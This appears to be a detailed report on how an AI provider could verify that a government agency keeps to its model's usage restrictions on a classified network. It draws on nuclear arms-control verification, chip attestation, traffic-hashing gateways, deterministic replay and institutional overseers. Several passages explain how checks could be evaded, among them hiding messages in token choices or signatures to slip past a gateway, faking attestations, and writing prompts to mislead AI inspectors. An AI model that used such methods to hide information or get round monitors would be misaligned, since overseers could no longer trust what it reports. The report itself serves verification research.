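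The team also wrote two versions of the software that do the same calculation, one in Ada and one in assembly language. Ada is a high-level language that a trained person can read fairly easily. A compiler has to translate it into the binary code that the instrument runs, so an inspector who approves the Ada text must also trust the compiler. In assembly language, each instruction corresponds closely to one instruction of the processor. The assembler that translates it does a much simpler job than a compiler, and an inspector could check parts of its output by hand. But assembly code is longer and harder to follow, so a reader is more likely to miss a mistake or a trick. The team wanted to find out which version would be easier to authenticate, but it gave no verdict in its 2015 account.

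The exercises did not properly test any of this. In 2009, the players assumed that both sides had already approved, authenticated and certified the equipment. In 2010, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that the instrument was not ready for use in real inspections. They added that it had become more complex and would probably become more so as they added functions, which makes authentication harder. In 2015 they still described it as a research tool.

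The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that joint design can help both sides trust a device. It recommended a detailed specification covering the data to collect, the analysis, the hardware, the software and the site conditions. It also found that authenticating equipment and keeping track of it takes a lot of time. An AI provider and an agency could write such a specification for most of an information barrier, including the log format, the counting program and the form of the answer. Specifying the classifier would be difficult because the provider wants to keep it secret.

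Inspectors may be able to find some tampering without opening a device. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) adapts a software security method in which a tester runs a system under many conditions and looks for unexpected behaviour. The researchers tried it on a sodium iodide detector similar to the one in Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) extends the work to three detectors from two manufacturers. Untampered detectors also differ from each other. Old labels on two of the three, both from the same manufacturer, give energy resolutions of 4.45% and 3.87%. A test that compares detectors has to allow for such differences without also accepting those caused by tampering. It could also miss a switch that responds only to a signal known to the host.

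### A processor older than the motive to tamper with it

Kütt and Glaser proposed building a warhead detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and arcade games. Nobody could have had a reason to plant a flaw in the chip to defeat the detector, because the detector's hardware and software did not exist when the chip was designed. It would also be very difficult to hide extra functions in the 6502, which has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed its circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor.

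Earlier detectors were much more complicated. One American system ran on Windows XP, and a device that Kütt and Glaser's group built in 2015 ran on Linux. The new prototype was an Apple IIe computer with two custom expansion cards, one to supply the detector with high voltage and one to turn its pulses into numbers. The control program was about 4,000 bytes.

The prototype compares an item with a template. It sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into 12 energy bands and calculates

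χ² = Σ (*M*<sub>i</sub> − *T*<sub>i</sub>)² / *T*<sub>i</sub>

where *M*<sub>i</sub> is the count for the item in band *i* and *T*<sub>i</sub> is the count in the template. A band with 130 counts where the template has 100 would add 9 to the total. An item passes if the total is below a limit that the two sides have negotiated. Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make a false one. They measured each 150 times, and the scores of the two items were clearly separate. A measurement took two to three minutes at a typical count rate.

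This is good evidence that an old processor is powerful enough, but it doesn't show that the whole device is trustworthy. The expansion cards are new, so a host could hide a switch in them and falsify the pulses before they reach the processor. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so inspectors would also have to rule out a doctored modern copy. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways to confirm a chip's age.

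A 6502 could not run a safety classifier. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. But a simple processor could do the last step, which is to receive the number of confirmed breaches, compare it with the limit and turn on a light. The American system that ran on Windows XP is a precedent, because its designers put the information barrier itself on a separate 8-bit microcontroller. An agency could inspect such a device thoroughly and be confident that only one bit gets out. The provider would gain much less, because it would still have to trust the large machine that sends the number.

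### How a chip attests to its software

AI chips are too complex for an inspector to check by eye, so the usual proposal is to have the chip itself produce evidence of what it is running. The evidence depends on digital signatures. A chip signs a message with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the message. For the log check, the process could work as follows:

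1. The provider sends the agency a new random number. An official carries it into the classified network.
2. The checking machine starts. Through a feature called secure boot, the chip checks the signature on its basic system software and refuses to run any version that the approving party has not signed. Baker and colleagues note that this party is normally the company that sells the chip.
3. The chip sets up a trusted execution environment, a protected area like the secure enclave in OpenMined's pilot. The classifier and the counting program load there.
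4. The chip measures the loaded software by calculating a hash, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the program would produce a completely different hash.
5. The program reads the log and works out the answer.
6. The chip puts the software's hash, the answer and the provider's random number into a short report and signs it. This signed report is the attestation.
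7. The official carries the report out. The provider checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it calculated from the agreed software, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so the report cannot be an old one.

Much of this already exists in commercial products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the H100's version, in which the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, secure boot checks the chip's software, and a protected area on the server's main processor verifies the attestation. Cloud customers use such features to hide their data from the cloud company.

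The agency has to certify the process too. It can cut the machine off from every network and read the counting program, but it can't read the classifier if the provider keeps it secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected party instead limit the output to something very small, such as pass or fail. The signature complicates this because it consists of several hundred bits that look random, and a malicious program or chip might be able to hide a message by choosing among several valid signatures. The agency should therefore ask for a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each report. If the chip doesn't support one, the official could check the signature inside the network and release only the answer, but the provider would then have to take the official's word for it.

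### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that this code ran on this chip and produced this answer, as long as the chip works as its maker describes and nobody else has the private key. The attestation would still be valid if the agency had deleted 1,000 requests from the log before the program read it, because it does not prove that the inputs were complete. The UK–Norway instrument had a similar limitation, since a green light gave no information about the rest of the building.

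The attestation also doesn't prove that a use had a permitted purpose. In the earlier example of phone locations, the program could confirm that the analyst had filled in the required entries, but not that they were true. An attestation wouldn't show that the classifier is accurate either. If the classifier misses half of all breaches, the chip will still attest to the count, even though it is much too low.

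An attestation is more useful if the signed report includes a hash of the log. The agency then cannot produce a different log in a dispute, and cleared inspectors who sample the records can confirm that they have the same file the program read. The hash does not show whether that file was complete when the program read it.

### Who holds the signing keys

The provider accepts the chip's signature because the manufacturer vouches for the signing key. This works well for a bank that rents a server from a cloud company, since neither of them controls the manufacturer. But a government agency physically possesses the chip and may also have legal power over its manufacturer. Nvidia, for example, is an American company, and American agencies are both its customers and part of the government that regulates it.

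With the manufacturer's help, an agency could cheat in at least two ways. The manufacturer could vouch for a key that the agency controls, which would let the agency sign reports about software that never ran. Or it could approve altered system software that passes secure boot and reports a false hash. There is no public evidence that an agency has done either. But the check is supposed to work even if the agency wants to deceive the provider, so the provider cannot assume that the manufacturer is independent of the agency.

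To help guard against the first method, the provider could record the public key of every chip in the checking machine before delivery and reject reports signed with any other key. Altered system software is harder to deal with. Baker and colleagues, who discuss agreements between rival states, suggest that the verifier might take over the manufacturer's authority to approve system software. An agency would be unlikely to allow this on the machines that run its AI model, because the provider could then block an update, which could conflict with the White House memorandum of June 2026. The agency might accept it on a separate machine that only checks logs, because operations would continue if that machine stopped. The parties could also require both signatures on each new version, so that neither could change the software alone.

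Physical possession of the hardware remains a problem whoever approves the software, because researchers with physical access have repeatedly defeated protections of this kind. According to a RAND report quoted by Ansari, Nvidia's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Software flaws are also a problem. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but each update changes the hash, so the parties need a quick way to agree on the new value and stop accepting the old one.

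### How ready the hardware is

Ansari uses a four-point scale, from currently deployable to speculative, to rate 20 proposed ways to govern AI through hardware. Five of the ratings are relevant to a classified network.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Possible use on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Cleared staff examine the machine and its seals |
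| Attestation that builds on today's commercial chips | Near-term | Detecting a wrong software version or a careless change |
| Attestation that can withstand a state with physical access | Requires research and development | Detecting deliberate deception by the agency |
| Trusted execution environments that prove facts about AI workloads | Requires research and development | Proving that the agreed classifier produced the answer |
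| Large training runs that start only when several parties sign | Speculative | A similar lock on changes to the checking software |

Ansari classes six mechanisms as verification and rates only one of them, physical inspection, as deployable today. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that manufacturers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Ansari also emphasises that the protected area on the H100 did not yet work across several chips at once. That rules out the largest AI jobs, but it matters less here because a small classifier could fit on one chip.

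Ansari also separates adversaries into commercial companies, well-funded groups and states, and argues that protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating cost companies and groups more than compliance and leaves evidence if a state cheats. Part of this argument is that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one. This is reasonable for a treaty that limits the training of large models, but much less reassuring for a log check, because the agency might need to alter only the few chips in the checking machine. But a small number of chips is also easier to seal and inspect.

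### Changes hidden inside the chip

Trusting an attestation also means assuming that the chip contains no secret circuit. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys ways to tamper with a chip between its design and the end of manufacturing, and techniques for detecting it. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) lists some of the same dangers. A chip designer may buy a ready-made part of the circuit that contains a malicious function, a manufacturer may change the chemical treatment of the silicon, or someone may put a different chip in the package. Nobody can repair such a change once the chip is in use. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a design that monitors the network cables and needs no jointly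 trusted processors.

Baker and colleagues describe a very thorough check, in which inspectors strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by examining different layers on different copies of the chip. The process destroys the chips, so they can check only a random sample. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so a sample of 20 would cost $600,000, plus the cost of the microscope work. Even a perfect match proves only that the manufacturer followed the design, which could itself contain a secret function. Checking the design would require the manufacturer to reveal some of its most valuable trade secrets.

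The provider could partly adapt Kütt and Glaser's idea to modern chips by buying servers at random from ordinary commercial stock, without saying what they are for. The manufacturer could not then have prepared those particular chips for the check. This would not protect against a secret function in every chip of that model, but such a function would also endanger the manufacturer's other customers, including the agency.

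### A separate machine for checking

Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could run such checks on a small group of separate computers, with each side guarding against the risk it worries about. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, while the host controls the room and everything that leaves it. In the AI case, the provider would deliver sealed servers to a room at the agency. The agency would shield the room against radio signals, allow no outside connection, search people as they leave and release only the agreed answer. The agency would also need its own rule against opening the servers, because a provider that finds a broken seal would have to discard the result.

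The provider could also run the classifier on chips from two different manufacturers and compare the flags. Tampering with only one kind of chip would probably make the flags disagree. Untampered chips can also produce slightly different scores for the same text, so the flags would differ for a few requests with scores near the limit. The parties would have to agree in advance how many differences to tolerate.

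This arrangement reduces the agency's advantage but does not remove it. The servers stay on the agency's premises between inspections, and once they have read a secret log, the provider cannot take them away to check for tampering. An inspector who wants to examine the data processor of the UK–Norway instrument after a measurement faces the same problem. Cleared staff could instead examine the servers on site, if the contract gives them the right to open the machines and bring in the instruments they need.

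## Showing which model ran and that no use was left out

Even a checking machine that nobody has tampered with can examine only what the host puts in front of it, so the initialisation problem remained unsolved in the 2009 exercise. The hosts supplied a censored history of the weapon with dates and signatures, and let a few inspectors compare the outer casing with documents that gave serial numbers and physical details. This connected the documents to the casing but not to its contents. Norway and the United Kingdom planned to have their instrument test the grade and minimum mass of the plutonium as well, but even then they expected it to show only that an item was consistent with a nuclear weapon.

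An AI provider is in a better position than the inspectors, who had no genuine Odin bomb for comparison. The provider has the original weights of its model and can calculate their hash. If the file on the agency's server has the same hash, it is the same model. If a contractor has converted the weights to a more compact format to make the model run faster, the parties would have to agree on the hash of the converted file.

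The hash identifies a file but does not show which model answered a particular request. An agency could keep the approved file on its server and send sensitive requests to a version it had retrained to refuse less often.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Customers of commercial AI services have a similar worry, because a company can advertise one model and run a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which answers from 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models did not statistically match those from the original weights. The paper investigates whether a model has a recognisable pattern of answers to trivial questions, using only one token (a word or part of a word) from each answer. For instance, if two models are asked many times for a number from one to ten, one might answer seven 80% of the time and the other 60%.

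Honest services also differ because they run the same model in different formats and with different software. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether any legitimate way of running the model could explain the answers. Its false alarm rate stayed within its limit at all 26 ordinary honest services it examined, and it could detect a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests costing only cents.

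On a classified network, a cleared official could put the same questions to the agency's system. This would be an easy check against wholesale replacement of the model, but it has two weaknesses. The agency might recognise the test questions and send them to the approved model. A substitution rate of 10% is also 10,000 times the rate in the earlier example, in which 10 requests in a million were forbidden.

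### Chain of custody

The inspectors in 2009 could not prove what the object was, so they concentrated on showing that the same object went through the whole process and that nothing else was taken out. They searched the rooms with hand-held gamma and neutron monitors before the work began. Using both made it harder for the host to hide material behind shielding. They checked every person, container and piece of equipment that crossed the boundary, and searched the rooms again at the end.

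The information barrier tested only the container that the host declared to hold the plutonium. The inspectors used ordinary detectors to confirm that all the other containers held nothing radioactive. Without these checks, the host could have carried the real plutonium out in one of those containers.

Seals identified the containers, showed whether anyone had opened them, and closed off other exits from the rooms. Cameras monitored places that the host considered harmless, such as ceilings and unused exits. The seals took a long time to apply and check, and some were hard to photograph in place. The inspectors said afterwards that they should have studied the area more thoroughly before rushing to finish the work.

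Most of these measures have a counterpart on a classified network, and so do most of their failures.

| In the 2009 exercise | Where it fell short | AI counterpart | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information barrier on the declared container | It could not identify an Odin bomb | Hash of the weights and fingerprint questions | The agency recognises the questions |
| Glitter-marked seals and photographs | Some seals peeled off painted walls | Signed log in which every entry depends on the one before | A request bypasses the log |
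| Radiation checks at the boundary | Slow, and the host supplied the monitors | A record of all traffic on links to the model's servers | A link that nobody declared |
| Cameras on unused exits | No view of the sensitive work | Alarms on unused network ports | Someone works directly at a server |
| Vehicles | Almost impossible to seal satisfactorily | Maintenance laptops and portable drives | One of them carries away a copy of the model |
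| Shrouded tools | Inspectors could neither seal them nor look underneath | Secret software on the same servers | It hides a second model |

Each entry in a signed log can include the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who changes or deletes an entry must recalculate all the later hashes. If the agency gives the verifier the latest hash every day, it cannot rewrite the log without contradicting a hash the verifier already has. This protects a request only after it has entered the log, so the verifier needs evidence from outside the log to establish that no use was left out.

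### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four subgoals. The verifier has to confirm that:

- the declared models and outputs came from the computations that the host declared;
- those computations comply with the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large computations;
- there are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

A host that wants to cheat will target the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. An agency with a perfectly accurate log could still run a second copy of the model somewhere else.

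Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals. Three depend on people, such as whistleblowers, and three on technology. In the on-chip layer, AI chips would sign a certificate for every job, naming the model, code and data. Secure boot might also stop the operator from deleting a certificate or running a job without one. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a licence, which would make hidden chips useless. An agency could hardly accept this licence requirement on its operational systems, given the White House memorandum against letting companies disable them. On-chip methods give the fullest view of what a chip does, but they depend on the kind of hardware security that researchers have repeatedly broken.

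One off-chip layer uses network taps to copy data that passes between machines, and the other uses analogue sensors to measure physical quantities such as power. With sensors, the verifier would re-run a sample of the declared jobs on trusted chips, then check whether the declared jobs account for all the chip time used. If the declared work should have taken 700 chip-hours but the chips were busy for 1,000, the host would have to explain the other 300.

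Researchers have begun to test the sensor approach. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how to detect whether a facility has secretly replaced inference, the ordinary work of answering requests, with a training run. The method looks for a rhythm in the power supply, modelled at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second for training and 0.3 to 0.7 for fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on new data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. Such sensors might reveal that an agency was retraining its copy of a model, but they would not distinguish a forbidden question from a permitted one, because the chip does the same kind of work for both.

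### Why a usage restriction is harder to check

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They also think a small deployment could fall within the sensors' margin of error, although on-chip certificates and network taps might still detect it.

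A forbidden task can be far smaller than that. Suppose a request and its answer contain 6,000 tokens, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At about two operations per parameter, the request takes 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, or a few seconds on one H100. A thousand H100s running for two months could do more than a billion times as much. The analyst who wants to match phones to names may need only a few requests on a single server.

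In June 2026, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper describes the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to defend against. A system that could detect it could also detect unapproved models and secret training. Cankaya therefore argues that the verifier needs evidence of every individual computation, not just totals such as the amount of computing power used.

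### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose collecting this evidence with a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. Guards and inspections ensure that the gateway is the only way in or out for data.
2. The gateway removes places where someone could hide a message. It overwrites the free fields in each data packet's header with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information.
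3. A processor calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The host keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes, and the host must produce the data behind them in a secure facility. If the data gives a different hash, the host has altered it.
5. The facility runs the declared model again on the recorded requests and compares the answers.

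Unlike the UK–Norway instrument, this design has no processor that both sides must trust. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. A passive splitter, a piece of optical fibre that divides a beam of light, gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends. The host recalculates the hashes to check that nothing else is getting out. It also retransmits the signal through its own device to remove any message hidden in the timing, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that the hashes are unchanged. To generate the random values, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. The components that both sides must inspect contain no computing logic, so they are much easier to check than a chip.

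The proposal needs some changes for a classified network because it is designed for customers outside the data centre, whose requests have to cross the boundary. Military analysts are already inside the network, so the gateway would have to be placed between their terminals and the model's servers. Nobody could be allowed to use the model from a keyboard attached to a server.

The agency would also have to keep the hashes from revealing its prompts. Nobody can reverse a hash, but a verifier can guess the text, calculate its hash and see whether the two match. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could try all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and recover the whole answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or covering about 100 packets with each hash. The number of hashes could still reveal how busy the system was.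 To avoid this, the agency could keep the hashes in a sealed device on its premises and release one combined hash each day, which would commit it to all the others.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of traffic would fill €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of what the data centre costs. At the 200 bytes they assume for every token sent out, an agency that receives a million answers of 600 tokens a day would need about 44 terabytes a year. That fits on two of the 28-terabyte drives in their estimate, which cost about €500 each.

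Nobody has yet built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100,000. They point out that the main components exist separately. Stock exchanges record traffic with similar taps, and other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

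Their paper leaves out several parts of the problem, including hidden data centres, the site's physical security, the replay method and whether a use was allowed. The gateway also records only what crosses the boundary, so a secret computation whose results stay inside would leave no trace in the traffic. The parties would need other evidence of how busy the chips were.

### Replaying the answers

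Replay shows which model produced an answer. If the agency used a retrained version, the original weights will usually give a different result. But replays of the correct model can differ too, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

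An AI chip adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. That tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model produces, which changes the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that answers varied considerably with a common 16-bit number format, even when the model always produced the most likely word. A 32-bit format almost eliminated the variation but needs more memory and computation.

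One response is to accept small differences, as *DiFR* (2025) does because real services use many kinds of chips and software. But any tolerance lets a dishonest host choose between acceptable words and so hide a message in an ordinary answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. For the agency with 600 million output tokens a day, that is about 7.5 megabytes, or several thousand pages of plain text. A host that had altered the model's software could use this to smuggle the answers to forbidden requests past the gateway.

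Another response is to make the model give identical results every time. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have added modes that do this. The paper proposes producing answers at normal speed, checking them with a fixed order of addition, and going back whenever the check gives a different result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) fixes the order of addition in the model's linear layers, which do much of the calculation. The results were identical on three generations of Nvidia chips.

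Fixing the order may not be necessary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested ordinary software and found that most of the apparent randomness comes from unrecorded conditions. Two runs matched exactly if they had the same chip type, model weights, software versions, division of work among chips, and number of requests processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the model chooses words at random, the host must also record the starting value of the random number generator.

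With these records, a verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. Its results exactly matched those of four types of chip for the feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of each layer in a language model. In a test of the other part, the attention block, all 71 million values matched.

The rounding errors can also be evidence of a hidden request. Adding another request to the group usually changed the final digits of the first request's results, so a false record of the group's size could fail the replay. The digits sometimes stayed the same, especially while the model was reading long texts. The content of the other requests never affected the digits, so the digits might reveal that an extra request existed but not its content.

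These results are strong for the systems Cankaya tested, but the program has so far imitated only a small model with four billion parameters. Most frontier models have a more complicated design that divides the work among specialised parts. Several models of this kind gave identical results on repeated runs, but Kimi-K2-Thinking did not, because its software added some numbers in whatever order they arrived. A change between two versions of Nvidia's software also altered internal values by 1% to 5%, so the agency and the provider would have to retest the replay after major updates.

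A replay needs the agency's prompts and the provider's weights, and both are already on the classified network. Cankaya's system overview proposes at least three separate computers in an isolated room, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each could replay the request on a fast commercial AI chip, but a simpler processor would withhold the recorded answer from the chip and compare it with the replayed one, so a chip trying to fake a match would have no answer to copy. Nothing would leave the room unless the computers agreed.

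If they disagreed, or if the replay gave a different answer, the parties would have to investigate, since a technical fault can look just like cheating. A host that could not produce the data behind a hash would fail at once. This rule is difficult for an agency that needs to withhold its most secret records. Allowing it to withhold only 0.01% would cover 100 requests a day, ten times the number of breaches in the earlier example.

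### How many records to check

Replaying everything would take about as much computing power as the original work, so the verifier would check a random sample. As with inspectors who read a sample of requests, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of checks and *p* is the fraction of records that are false. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. The total number of records hardly matters, so the method works well for enormous data centres. But if only one record in 100,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 3% chance, and the verifier needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

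Computers can do this many checks, although people could not. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 replays of average length would keep about three large server processors busy for a day, or at least 30 if the replays also had to imitate the rounding. With rounding included, 300,000 replays would occupy roughly 30 processors for a quarter. The agency in the example would handle 90 million requests in that time, so the replays would cover one request in 300.

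Looking for deleted records takes much less computation because it requires only hashes. One hashing circuit of the kind Cankaya and colleagues describe processes 34 gigabits a second, so it could handle the agency's 120 gigabytes of daily output in about half a minute. The checking machine could therefore recalculate every hash and compare it with the gateway's list, which would expose even one missing answer. It would have to do the same for prompts and all other traffic on the link, such as file transfers and maintenance sessions.

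Neither check finds a forbidden request that the agency has recorded truthfully. If an analyst asks the approved model to track a journalist in Ohio, the hashes will match and the replay will give the same answer. Someone or something still has to read the record and recognise the breach. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the records inside the isolated room, and that better inspectors could recheck old records later. It is not yet known how accurate they would be, or whether a user could write a prompt that misleads them. They would also have the same problem with false alarms that makes safety classifiers unreliable for rare breaches.

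### Copies outside the boundary

The gateway and the replay cover only the servers that the agency has declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. They see promise in keeping the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. They also warn that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of further research.

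A provider has a narrower task than the parties to a treaty. Its contract covers only its own model, so an agency that does the forbidden work with another company's model has not broken the provider's restriction, and the provider does not need to find every AI chip the agency owns. But a copy of a model is harder to find than the large buildings and shipments of thousands of chips that a treaty inspector can look for, because it is a file that may fit on a portable drive and run on one server.

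On declared servers, the verifier could check that memory has no room for a second model. Cankaya's system overview describes filling the memory with random data and requesting randomly chosen pieces of it. Reading from the server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would put them out of service for tens of minutes. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can use such timing to tell one server's memory from another's.

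To account for copies elsewhere, the chain of custody would have to begin at the provider. When a company hands the weights to a contractor, as Anthropic does, someone could copy the file before it reaches a monitored server. The provider could instead deliver the weights encrypted, with keys held only by the chips in the declared servers. A copied file would then be useless unless the agency could extract a key from a chip in its possession. Baker and colleagues think an arrangement like this might let a verifier know about every use of a model, even small ones.

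## Relying on cleared overseers and insiders

A replay can prove that the approved model answered a request, but someone still has to read the request and decide whether the contract allowed it. The US government already employs people to read secret records and check on the agencies that hold them. A provider could let these people review the requests and accept their conclusions. They can look up the order behind a search, question the analyst and trace an answer into another system, whereas a classifier could only process the log. But the provider would depend on people it did not choose, most of whom have no duty to tell it anything.

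### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits a government agency from within and investigates fraud, waste and abuse. The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency each have one. By law the Pentagon's inspector general may see all of the department's records, including classified ones. But the secretary of defence can stop an audit that would require access to operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive material, if the secretary decides that national security demands it. Much of the AI use on a classified network would fall into these categories. The inspector general must report the block within 30 days to the congressional committees that oversee the department, so the secretary cannot hide it from them.

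Inspectors general report to the head of their agency and to Congress, and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department. They often publish an unclassified version of their findings. Anyone, including a provider, can send a complaint to the Pentagon inspector general's hotline. The office decides whether to investigate, and it may never tell the provider what it found.

The president appoints the Pentagon's inspector general and can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again. An inspector general who expects the same treatment has a reason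 to avoid subjects that the White House cares about, such as the dispute with Anthropic.

An inspector general can also examine less than a provider would like. In a 2024 evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office, the DoD Inspector General set out to assess both the office's policy work and the AI products it bought and developed. The evaluators then decided the policy work needed urgent attention and dropped the products.

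### Congressional committees

The armed services and intelligence committees of the House and Senate oversee most classified work. Their members need no security clearance, because their elected office gives them access, but their staff do. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". For the most sensitive matters, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, and the Pentagon can disclose certain secret programmes only to the senior members of the defence committees. These members often have to work without the specialist staff who would know what to ask about an AI system.

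The president cannot remove members of a congressional committee. Party leaders choose them, and a committee led by the president's party may be reluctant to investigate. If an agency refuses to hand over records, the committee can subpoena them, but the resulting court fight can outlast a two-year Congress. A provider can ask any member to look into its concerns and will usually get a meeting, but the member does not have to act.

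The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of CIA detention and interrogation shows how much such an inquiry can achieve and how long it can take. Starting in 2009, committee staff read more than six million pages in a building the CIA had leased, on computers it had supplied. In 2014 the agency's own inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files, a risk inspectors take whenever they work on the host's equipment. The committee still published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, more than five years after the investigation began. The summary gave the public far more information than a pass or fail answer would have.

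Members of Congress who learn of a problem may be unable to describe it publicly. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law. In 2013 a leak revealed what he meant. A provider that heard such a warning about its model would know something was wrong but not which restriction to enforce.

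### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific causes. These rules give GAO the strongest formal protection of the overseers.

GAO's access is more limited. It has a general right to agency records and can sue for them, but it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. The basic list of what to audit is also incomplete. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones, and in July 2025 it noted that the department is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies must submit.

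GAO mainly does work that is required by law, requested by congressional committees or started by its own leadership. A provider can submit a tip but needs a committee's support to get a full review. GAO normally publishes its reports and gives Congress a classified version where necessary, so the provider would learn only what the public learns.

### The Pentagon's own AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI and oversees "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. It would be the easiest overseer for a provider to approach, since it awarded the 2025 contracts to the four AI companies. But it is part of the host, and the secretary can replace its chief or reorganise it at any time.

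GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, gives two reasons to doubt that this office would enforce a provider's restrictions. In August 2025 the department made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. And according to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy clarified that Responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses. An official who follows the strategy would therefore try to avoid buying a restricted model.

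The office also has too few staff for its existing work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of its 10 authorised Responsible AI positions by February 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the GAO report, adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the programme across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it has no charter setting how often it should meet. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the programme's 2022 plan were unfinished. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing problem.

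GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one selected use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question about the selected case | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | Four said that none did |
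| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

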